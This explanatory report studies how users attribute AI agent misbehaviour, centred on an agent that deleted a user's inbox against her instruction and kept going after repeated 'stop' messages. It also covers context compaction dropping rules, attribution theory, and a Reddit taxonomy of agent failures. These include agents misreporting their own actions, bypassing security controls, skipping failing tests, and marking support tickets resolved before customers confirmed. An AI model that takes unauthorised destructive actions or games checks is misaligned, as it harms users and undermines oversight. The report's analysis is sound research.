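# How users diagnose and attribute misbehavior in AI agents

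## What are the possible explanations when an AI agent misbehaves?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a file system, a browser or a command line. People use agents to write software, sort mail and book travel. They usually give an instruction in ordinary language and leave the agent to work. Sometimes the agent does something its user ruled out, or reports work it never did, and the user has to decide what went wrong. Psychologists call this an attribution, a judgement about what caused a behavior and who or what is responsible for it.

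Research on attribution goes back to the 1950s and mostly concerns how people judge other people. AI agents don't fit it neatly, because they are products that can break like any other, but they also apologise and give reasons in fluent sentences. A user can easily shift from talking about what needs fixing to talking about what the agent is to blame for. In one case from early 2026, people offered nearly every kind of explanation within days.

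### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted screenshots of an AI agent deleting her email (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The post spread widely because alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on a Mac mini in her home and that she instructed through a chat app. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

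It did not do so on the real inbox. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. One had the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", and another had "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

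Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent said the damage came to hundreds of emails, apologised, and promised it would not happen again. It also said it had written the approval rule into its memory.

Yue instead said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", which shortens the agent's working record, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. She also called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident. Another user suspected that she had standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had already deleted every such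 line she could find but may have missed one, and said "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

The agent's confession is hard to reconcile with Yue's explanation. If compaction had removed the rule, the agent did not have it during the deletions, and "I remember" can only refer to when Yue asked her question, which mentioned the rule. Other agents have produced similar confessions, and how far to believe them is a separate question.

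### Where a fault can lie

"The agent did it" can mean at least six things. The model is the trained network that reads text and produces text, including commands. It cannot access an inbox without a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. OpenClaw is a harness, and each owner chooses which model it runs on.

At each step the model works from its context, which consists of the harness's instructions, the conversation so far and the output of every tool. In Yue's case, that output included the contents of a great many emails. Some of the context comes from an instruction file, a set of standing rules that the harness gives the agent in each session (commonly named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md). Yue had been looking for "be proactive" lines in such files. The user's request for the particular task is another possible source of misbehavior,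 as are the provider's settings. The company that serves the model decides which version answers and how long it reasons by default, and it can change either without the user noticing.

An agent's behaviour depends on the combination of these parts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. The agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. A user who has tried only one combination has therefore learned rather little about the model itself.

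*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from 695 documented incidents that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. The paper lists the OpenClaw inbox as a failed intervention, in which the user, Yue, saw the problem, tried to stop it and could not. Compaction concerns what happened earlier that evening, before Yue saw the problem.

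### How compaction can remove a rule

A context has a maximum size. When a session nears that limit, the harness has a model summarise the work so far, discards the old conversation and continues from the summary. This process, called context compaction, usually happens at 90 to 95% of the limit, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The agent loses anything the summary omits, unless it is also in a file that the agent can read again.

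Prohibitions are especially likely to be lost when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. Using a language model as judge, they found that 19% were missing from the next summary. The loss rate was only 6.2% for descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% for instructions about how to work and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. A judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5%, so these figures are approximate. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a prohibition even though it needs the prohibition to do the task correctly.

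Later summaries also lose more constraints, because each summary draws on the one before. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

Yue's rule told the agent what not to do, and she gave it only in the chat. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* states that "the model only remembers what is written to files in the agent workspace." Her critics raised the same point. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* lists the memory file, which the agent edited after the incident, among the safeguards she could have used beforehand.

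Compaction could therefore have caused the misbehavior in Yue's case. To test whether it has this effect, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment based on that case. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, more than the agent's context could hold, and asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Only this instruction kept the agent from using the delete tool. After compaction, a script prompted the agent with phrases such as "Keep going", none of which gave permission to delete. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted mail in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

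That is good evidence that the mechanism Yue described is real, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because the 100 sessions branched from only 20 distinct starting runs and the model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that lags far behind current ones. Nobody has published the summary that Yue's own agent was working from.

### Three readings and two alternatives

Most explanations of an agent's misbehavior treat it as a bug, a trait, or willful disregard. If it is a bug, something broke. If it is a trait, the model tends to do this sort of thing. If it is willful disregard, the agent knew the rule and chose to break it.

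People applied all of these explanations to Yue's inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the event in a single machine-written sentence as both a malfunction and an agent ignoring commands. Landymore treats the problem as a trait when he describes OpenClaw as error-prone "like every other AI model". He then treats it as disregard, presenting the agent's line about nuking the remaining mail as a retort to Yue, "blowing her off". But in the screenshot, the line is a comment inside a command, the kind of note that programmers and models write to label a step, and it was not addressed to her.

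Two further explanations move the fault away from the agent's conduct. One is that the user asked badly, which was the view of many commenters and, up to a point, of Yue. The other is that the company changed something: a new model version, a different default, an update to the harness. (A looser form of that complaint holds the company responsible whether or not anything changed. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford using that phrase for firms that answer a failure with "the algorithm did it".)

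The five explanations differ in what they lead one to expect if Yue were to try again.

If this was a bug, whether the agent fails depends on the size of the inbox. A small inbox never fills the context, so nothing goes wrong, which matches the weeks of success. A large inbox would cause the deletions again until someone fixes the harness or stores the rule where compaction can't remove it.

If the misbehavior came from a trait of the model, saving the approval rule to a file will help less than the user might hope. The agent will sometimes act without approval even when the rule is in its context. It will also do this on other tasks and in other harnesses, and switching models will change how often it happens.

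If the agent willfully disregarded the rule, the rule must have been in its context when it started deleting. We would also expect the agent to break the rule again on a second run, when the rule is demonstrably present and gets in the way of finishing the job. If the agent lost its delete tool, we would expect it to look for another way to empty the inbox. A single incident can't settle the harder question of what further evidence would justify calling the behavior a choice, or scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not want).

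If Yue's request was at fault, a better request should fix the problem with the same model and harness. Her wording was hard to misread, so the fault must lie in where she put the rule and how large a task she attached to it. But saving the rule in the memory file would then be expected to stop the deletions, just as it would if the harness had a bug. Rerunning the task can't settle whether Yue should have saved the rule or the harness should have kept it, because both explanations involve the same mechanism and differ only in who was responsible.

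If a change by the company caused the misbehavior, the failures would start when that change was made. The agent would also start failing on the test inbox, other users would complain in the same week, and going back to the old version would fix the problem. Yue's account suggests a different cause, since it was the inbox that changed.

A single rerun is a poor test of any of these explanations. If the true rate of unapproved deletion is 30%, as in the laboratory version, one rerun will come out clean 70% of the time even with nothing fixed. It takes nine clean runs in a row before the chance of this happening by luck falls below one in twenty (0.7 to the ninth power is about 0.04). Yue's weeks with the small inbox did not test compaction, however many runs they included, because that inbox had never triggered it.

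### What theories of attribution add

The study of attribution starts with Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), which argued that people explain an outcome by weighing forces in the person against forces in the environment. If someone rows across a lake, an observer credits some mix of ability, effort, calm water and luck, and also asks whether the person meant to do it. Heider called intended outcomes cases of personal causality, and said observers can recognize them because the person keeps the same end but changes the means to get around obstacles. AI agents do this all the time, so it is an unreliable sign of disobedience. An agent that keeps finding new ways to clear an inbox is clearly pursuing a goal, but the goal may have come from a faulty summary.

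In "An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion" (1985), Bernard Weiner sorted causes along three dimensions. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the actor. Stability is whether the cause lasts, which determines what people expect next time. Controllability is whether anyone could have chosen to change the cause, which largely determines how people feel about the outcome. They tend to be angry about a failure the actor could have prevented and sympathetic about one he couldn't. When the actor is an AI agent, we have to specify who could have controlled the cause. An agent can't change a habit left over from training while it works on a task, but the company that trained it can.

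In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to predict its behavior from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, as everybody does with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would be rational for it to do, which is the only practical way to play against a chess computer. One can take the intentional stance without blaming the agent. In the session that Wang, Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the summary recast the job as deleting promotional mail and spam. An agent that "believed" this and "wanted" to finish would delete the mail, and that explanation doesn't involve disobedience.

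Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out the path model of blame in "A Theory of Blame" (2014). In this model, an observer of a bad outcome first asks whether the actor caused it, then whether the actor did so intentionally. Blame depends on the actor's reasons if the actor caused the outcome intentionally, and otherwise on whether the actor was obliged and able to prevent it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in "Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim", turned these steps into yes-or-no questions for mock jurors judging harm that involved AI. They left out the question about reasons because all their cases were unintentional.

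The path model helps with Yue's case because it requires specifying which act was intentional. The agent may have intended to delete the mail, in whatever sense an agent intends anything, without intending to break the rule. If the summariser had dropped the rule, the remaining questions are about the obligations and capacities of the people involved. Yue could have saved the rule to a file, and the harness's developers could have excluded such rules from summarisation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that the developers' option is practical, since a small model that copied users' standing rules into a separate list preserved more than 90% of them.

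| Reading | Heider | Weiner | Dennett | Malle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Impersonal cause, often in the model's surroundings | Usually outside the model; lasts until someone repairs it; beyond the agent's control | Design stance, or physical stance once the design fails | Unintentional: who should have prevented it, and who could have? |
| Trait | A lasting disposition, comparable to ability | Inside the model; stable; beyond the agent's control but not its developer's | Design stance, applied to what training produced | Unintentional: the same questions, put mainly to the developer |
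| Willful disregard | Personal causality: an intention | Inside the model; may vary from run to run; within the agent's control | Intentional stance, with the rule among the agent's beliefs | Intentional: what were the reasons? |

### When more than one reading is true

The inbox experiment suggests that more than one of the table's explanations can apply at once, though the table makes them look like rivals and users often argue as if they were. In 75 of the 100 sessions, the agent resumed from a summary that had lost the rule. It deleted mail in 28 of those sessions and left the mail alone in the other 47. In the 25 sessions where the rule survived, it deleted mail in two. Losing the rule clearly mattered, but it did not by itself determine whether the agent deleted mail.

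The researchers then repeated the 100 sessions with the rule restated in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A missing rule can't easily explain those 13. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, deleting eight emails. A user watching that would probably see insolence, but a trained tendency to push on with the task would look the same, and the harness had triggered it by cutting the context at an awkward point.

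When an agent's rules go missing from a compaction summary, the cause can be partly a trait of the model as well as a bug in the harness, because a model writes the summary. Salle and colleagues held the harness and the summary prompt constant and still found that GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three anti-cheating rules per compaction, against 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. It is defensible to blame either the harness, for relying on the model to keep the rules, or the model, for not keeping them. Misbehavior can also lead to the missing rules instead of resulting from them. In these runs, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the test was meant to check) began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started.

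What happened to Yue that evening probably also has more than one explanation. Compaction may explain the first deletion, but it doesn't obviously explain what happened between 6:01 and 6:03, when she was typing new orders that no earlier summary could have dropped. The screenshots are consistent with three explanations for those minutes. The harness may have held her messages until the running job finished, in which case the model never had them. She may have failed to trigger OpenClaw's built-in "stop" command, which readers told her about, according to Tom's Hardware. Her messages all contained other words, which could be considered a user error or a terrible design for an emergency stop. Or the model may have had her messages in its context and carried on anyway.

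## What do users believe about how an agent works?

When an agent deletes another file after its user has typed "stop", the user may think that the agent defied them or that the message was delayed. Which explanation they choose depends on whether they know that a harness can hold messages back, as may have happened with Yue's messages. That knowledge is part of the user's mental model, their picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does.

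A wrong mental model tends to produce a wrong diagnosis because people can only blame the parts they know about. When an agent loses a rule, a user who has never heard of context compaction can't suspect it, and may see only the model or themselves as possible causes.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman watched people use calculators and other machines, and described their mental models of them in "Some Observations on Mental Models" (1983). The models were incomplete, and they were unstable because people forgot details they hadn't used for a while. They also had no firm boundaries, so people mixed up similar devices. Some calculator users pressed the clear key several times when once was enough. Norman called such habits superstitious, but they took little effort and saved people from having to remember how the machine worked.

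These weaknesses can easily appear when people use agents. For example, a developer who switches between Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) may well expect a permission setting learned in one to work the same way in another.

### Experiments on mental models

"Tell Me More?" (2012), by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, tested whether a better mental model helps people control a system. Sixty-two people used a music recommender over five days, and some of them got a short tutorial on how it chose songs. The tutorial led to sounder mental models, and the people whose models improved most were more likely to get the recommender to play what they wanted. "Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?" (2013), by the same group, varied how much of the system an explanation covered and how faithful it was. Coverage mattered more, though people lost trust in heavily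 simplified explanations. If that carries over to agents, a user gains more from knowing that compaction exists than from knowing exactly how one component works.

Technical knowledge isn't enough, however. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* (Gero et al., 2021) describes a study of a game in which a player guesses a word from an AI partner's one-word clues. Some people thought aloud while playing, and a larger group played online and then answered a survey about the AI. Players who won more often estimated its abilities more accurately. The researchers concluded that people need to analyse how a system behaves as well as understand the underlying technology. For example, someone can know how a language model predicts text without knowing whether a particular agent asks before deleting something.

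In "Beyond Accuracy" (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied something narrower, users' knowledge of where an AI makes mistakes. Online workers judged whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned four cents for accepting correct advice, lost sixteen for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the work themselves. Always accepting the advice would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could profit only by learning which objects the AI got wrong. They did this better when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule than when the rule was complicated or held only some of the time.

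Agents' errors are mostly the kind that are hard to predict. In the inbox experiment described earlier, only some sessions ended in deletions, and the user could not have predicted which ones from anything visible in the mailbox. Updates can make prediction harder still. "Updates in Human-AI Teams" (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that a more accurate AI can make the team perform worse if it errs in new places, because the user is still guarding against the old errors. Users who suspect a secret downgrade may therefore be reacting to a real improvement.

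A diagnosis can also affect how much a person learns afterwards. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (Villareale and Zhu, 2021) describes a party game in which players try to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. Players who blamed themselves for a failed question tended to learn more about how the speaker worked, for example that it relied on keywords. Players who blamed the AI kept asking questions that made sense to them. This was a preliminary analysis of a single session, and the causation could run the other way, since a player who understands the speaker can more easily see how to change a question.

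### Folk theories

A mental model can be private, but people also share their explanations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. Lin stresses that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too. One of his examples is "It's just autocomplete," which is true of the way developers first train a language model but misleading about a finished product that can use tools.

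Much of the earlier research concerns social media. In a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, 25 did not know that an algorithm selected the posts in their feed. When a friend's posts never appeared, some had concluded that the friend was hiding them or had lost interest. They had attributed the algorithm's ranking decisions to their friends' intentions because friends were the only other party they could see. In a 2016 follow-up, the researchers catalogued ten folk theories of the feed, including the idea that it favours the friends a user interacts with most.

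People can form theories about a system before they use it. Michael DeVito and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 100,000 tweets with the hashtag #RIPTwitter, which spread after news that Twitter would rank its timeline by algorithm. Many users already had expectations about what the algorithm would do. In later interviews (2018), DeVito traced such theories both to people's own experience on a platform and to outside sources such as the press and friends. A new OpenClaw user who has read about the deleted inbox starts with a theory of what goes wrong, and may use it to explain the next odd result.

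Surprising outputs are the other main source of these beliefs, and people interpret the same output differently. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer-science background or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which examined manipulative chatbot replies, some participants thought the model was trying to persuade them with flattery, while others insisted that it was merely predicting text. In this report's terms, some people attributed the output to a bug or a trait, and others to an intention.

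### Treating computers as people

Users may talk about an agent's intentions without believing it has any. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber raised this problem in "Computers Are Social Actors" (1994). In one experiment, a computer tutored people and then asked them how well it had done. People who answered on that same computer rated it more kindly than people who answered on a different one, as if to be polite to it. Byron Reeves and Nass collected many such results in *The Media Equation* (1996) and argued that people generally apply social rules to machines.

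People who responded socially to computers in experiments typically denied that they would do so. In "Machines and Mindlessness" (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon took this as evidence that the behavior is mindless, meaning that words and turn-taking trigger social habits without people considering whether a machine warrants them. In "Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents" (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue instead that people treat a robot somewhat as they treat a puppet, engaging with the character while knowing what it is made of. Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on politeness toward desktop computers, found no effect, and suggested that people respond socially only to technology that is still fairly new.

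The dispute affects how to interpret complaints about agents. "It ignored me" may express a belief about the agent, a reflex, or just the shortest way to say that the output didn't match the instruction, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Marketing may also influence the wording, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people attribute different mental capacities to language models after a video presents them as companions instead of machines or tools.

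Users may expect an agent to act like a person in a particular role even if they don't think it has a mind. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers use the coding agent Cursor on 33 real software issues. The developers saw it more as an assistant than as a colleague or adviser. They also instructed it somewhat as a manager instructs an engineer, sharing expert knowledge more often in feedback (65% of requests to revise code) than at the start (49% of requests for new code).

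A human assistant asked a question about code usually answers it without changing the code. In a study of Cursor running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not asked for changes. One developer said it had "anticipated what I wanted to do", while another had to reject the changes. The model dates from 2024, so the 38% is not a guide to current agents, but users who expect an agent to do only what they asked, as a human assistant would, will still see overreach where others see initiative.

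### From writing prompts to handing over tasks

When language models became widely available, J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues studied how people without AI expertise instruct them, in "Why Johnny Can't Prompt" (2023). They asked ten people to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Participants made changes as ideas occurred to them and often judged a change by a single conversation. They expected a plain request to work as it would with a person, and when it didn't, they tended to conclude that the model couldn't do the task. They were inferring a lasting trait from one trial, when another wording might have worked. (Models of that period followed plain instructions much less reliably than today's do, so the expectation itself has become more reasonable.)

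Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) studied this question for agents in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. They sorted 102 products marketed as AI agents by what the advertising promised, then recruited 31 people who had never used an agent, though most used chatbots often. Each person had an hour to work on two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants used either Manus or OpenAI's Operator, both of which can control a web browser, and said aloud what they thought was happening.

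Most participants managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, but the researchers still identified five barriers. The agents' behavior didn't match users' mental models. The agents assumed users trusted them before they had earned it, for instance by asking for account passwords. They didn't adapt to different ways of working together, produced more text than people could follow, and were poor at recognising when they were stuck.

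The first barrier led to some misdiagnoses. Operator has a "Take Over" function that lets the user control the browser, for example to log in. When it asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, though the agent only needed a login. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." Another participant noticed how many progress reports Manus wrote and wondered whether hiding them would speed it up.

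Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. Those who looked for a cause blamed incompatible websites, security settings on their own computers, or themselves. One said, "That could just be my own ignorance of the platform". Shome and colleagues call these causes arbitrary, which seems a little harsh. They suspect that anti-bot protection on the websites was often responsible, so the people who blamed the websites were close, although they could not have known this from what was on the screen.

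Participants still rated the agents favourably, with average usability scores between about 70 and 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and task, and some judged the agents charitably even when a task failed. Novelty may partly explain this. The study had no comparison group using chatbots, so it can't show that agents cause these problems. It does suggest why the problems matter more with agents, since a user can correct a chatbot's misunderstanding by sending another message, but an agent may already have acted on it.

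### What tools the agent has

Two products with nearly identical chat windows can differ in whether they can open a web page or run a program. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that had no tools. They screened 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 450 in which a user's request presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. Users expected it to read a web page in 221 of these conversations and to run code in 84. The screening was selective, so the counts don't show how common the beliefs were, and some users may have been testing what the chatbot could do.

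The chatbot often did not correct users' mistaken beliefs. A simple text search found an explicit refusal in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, which a text-only system can't easily fake, and 25.3% when they wanted it to read a web page, which it can fake. None of the people who asked for images repeated the request in a second conversation, but 18% of those who expected web access did. People could be identified only by IP address. This pattern would make sense if people correct a belief once they see it fail, but those who got a refusal may also have stopped using the service.

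A false belief about a chatbot's tools can lead users to blame the wrong thing. In one exchange, a user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot couldn't open the link, so it guessed the column names, and the program crashed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot told them to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns. A user who believed the chatbot had read the dataset would then suspect a problem with the data rather than with the chatbot's guess.

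Current agents often have web access and can run code, so these particular beliefs are now true more often. Whether they are true in a given case depends on which tools that agent has under its current settings.

### What the agent remembers

The belief most relevant to Yue's case is that an agent remembers every rule it was given. In his account of language models, Lin distinguishes three things that people call memory, which helps show what is wrong with this belief. The first is what the model absorbed in training, which stays fixed during use. The second is the context. The third is whatever the product saves outside the model and puts back into the context later, such as a user profile or an instruction file. A rule typed into the chat is only in the context, and after compaction removes it from the context, the user can still scroll up and read it in the chat.

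In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves facts from earlier chats. Some thought memory existed only within a single chat, and opened a new one to reset a model that was stuck on a bad instruction. Others believed their conversations were used to train the model. A third group thought the system selected or summarised points and stored them separately, which is closer to how the feature works. Many participants said they didn't know how memory worked, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

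Each mistaken belief leads users to overlook a different cause of misbehavior. People who think a new chat wipes everything won't suspect that a saved memory from last month is behind an odd decision. People who think the model learns from each correction will be baffled or offended when it repeats yesterday's mistake, which looks to them like stubbornness. But if nothing saved the correction, the agent started today's session without it.

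Saving a rule in a file doesn't fully solve this, because the harness still has to load the file. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders, which the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, and the product's automatic mode included an instruction to prefer shell commands. The agent therefore edited files in those subfolders without receiving the rules, and it corrupted one file. The user noticed days later, after the damage had reached the backups.

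### What a rule can enforce

That case is one of 30 that *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs from public issue trackers for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. For each case, Yan compared the limit the user relied on with what the software enforced. In only three cases had the user correctly understood a safeguard that then failed. One Gemini CLI user set up rules against dangerous commands and checked that all 14 were active, but the agent still deleted a branch of the project twice.

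In five cases the user had treated a written instruction as if software enforced it. A deny rule in the harness is supposed to block a command whatever the model produces, whereas a sentence in a prompt or an instruction file only influences the model. Another Gemini CLI user asked the agent to leave recent notes alone and to show a list before deleting old ones. It deleted thousands of current notes. People who confuse the two kinds of rule will call this a broken safeguard, when no safeguard existed. (A commenter also pointed out that the unpunctuated request could be misread, so the user's wording may share the blame.)

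Another five cases involved abilities the user didn't know about. One agent, for example, had access to the user's sign-in email address and put it into the records of code changes. In the remaining 17 cases, more than half of the total, a control worked as built but the user couldn't see how much it affected. A "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off one user's permission rules for three days while the product's diagnostic reported no problem. This confusion can also make an agent look stubborn. Users who had given Codex full access found that it still refused deletions they had explicitly authorised, because a hidden setting for each task overrode the visible one.

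Yan does not count the subfolder rules as a defect in the narrow sense, because the loader did what its developers designed it to do. A user could fairly call it a bug when one feature of a product silently disables another. Whether something "broke" depends partly on whether it is judged by the user's mental model or the developer's. Yan chose well-documented cases and was the only coder, so the 17-to-3 split is not an estimate of how often either happens. Still, the users in these cases were mostly experienced developers, and novices presumably find it harder to tell which limits are real.

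Developers' confidence that they understand their agents is a poor guide to whether they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents took the actions they claimed to take. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, said they understood their agents only partly or not at all. "I only understand the output of what it's giving me", one said. Another said that users can't tell what instructions guide sub-agents, the helpers to which a main agent hands parts of a job. If a sub-agent breaks a rule, these users can't tell whether it ever received that rule.

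## What do users complain of, and how do they explain it?

Users often can't see what instructions an agent received, but they can see what it did, and many describe it on Reddit. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They were looking for delegation failures, cases in which an agent handles a delegated task in a way that departs from what the user expected. This can happen even when the task succeeds, for example when an agent fixes the right bug but also rewrites three files nobody mentioned.

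### What users report on Reddit

The researchers read posts until they had 15 delegation failures from each community, and sorted those 120 posts into categories. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search larger and larger samples for failures that fitted none of the categories, until it found no new ones. The resulting scheme, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. The same model then labelled every failure it found in the whole collection.

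To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 95 posts by hand. Averaged over the categories, about 95% of the labels the model assigned were right (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found (recall 0.66). The real recall could be lower, because the model had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts and only 25 were drawn at random from the collection.

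The model found failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total. Some posts described several, which brought the number of instances to 6,623.

| Group | Share of instances | Categories in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), wastes time or money (9.1%), stops too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Breaks an explicit instruction (13.0%), departs from the expected procedure (11.5%), plans badly (1.8%), fails to adapt its plan (0.5%) |
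| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its own actions (10.3%), its surroundings (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Does work outside the task (7.5%), takes a serious step without asking (4.2%), bypasses a security control (1.3%), asks needlessly (1.2%), leaves its assigned role (0.8%), misuses sub-agents (0.6%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Sounds too certain (3.6%), agrees against the evidence (1.4%), flatters or apologises too much (1.3%), overrates its own work (0.5%) |
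| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | A single category |

Four categories make up half of all instances: running on without progress, breaking an explicit instruction, departing from the expected procedure, and misreporting what the agent did. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, watched Cursor apologise 64 times and try to stop itself 294 times. Taking a serious step without asking, as in the case of the deleted inbox, accounts for only 4.2%.

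These shares of complaints are a poor guide to how often agents fail in each way. People post about what annoys or frightens them, and a survey of 73 users in the same paper found no relation between a failure's rank on Reddit and the share of people who had experienced it. The shares also depend on which communities the posts came from. Nearly half of the posts that described a failure came from r/ClaudeAI, where complaints about flattery and false reports are relatively common. Agents that keep running without making progress come up most in the two communities for people who run models on their own computers.

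Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31.43% of reports to 20.65%, while the share of termination and resource failures grew by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them bigger jobs, in which an agent can waste more time and money. That is plausible, but the number of complaints about adherence could have risen even as their share fell. Agents also still break instructions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) studied session logs and found that violations of a developer's constraints accounted for 38.33% of the misalignment.

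### Labels that already explain

Some of the category names interpret the behavior. The category for reward hacking, for example, is called "deceptive optimization", which suggests an intent to deceive. In one post, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. In another, a company measured its support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets, and the agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

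The word "deceptive" implies that the agent meant somebody to believe something false, but neither story includes that claim. The skipped tests may have been in plain view in the code. The category's formal definition also leaves out deception and covers only apparent success without fulfilling the objective.

The definition of the autonomy group makes a different kind of attribution. It places the fault in the model by describing the agent as one that "reasons incorrectly" about what the user has authorised. But an agent whose summary has lost a rule, as in the inbox experiment, may reason correctly from what is left in its context.

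Other researchers use different names for similar conduct. *Wink* (2026), which examined coding sessions that users had marked with a "dislike", uses headings such as "Specification Drift" and "Did Not Follow Instructions". *Willful Disobedience* (2026) applies the term in its title to agents that don't comply with their prompts, for example by doing simple arithmetic themselves instead of calling a calculator tool as instructed. The paper also discusses whether this is a feature or a bug, since skipping the tool saves time and the answer may be right. The same conduct can count as drift in one paper and disobedience in another, so a count of either doesn't show how often agents disobey.

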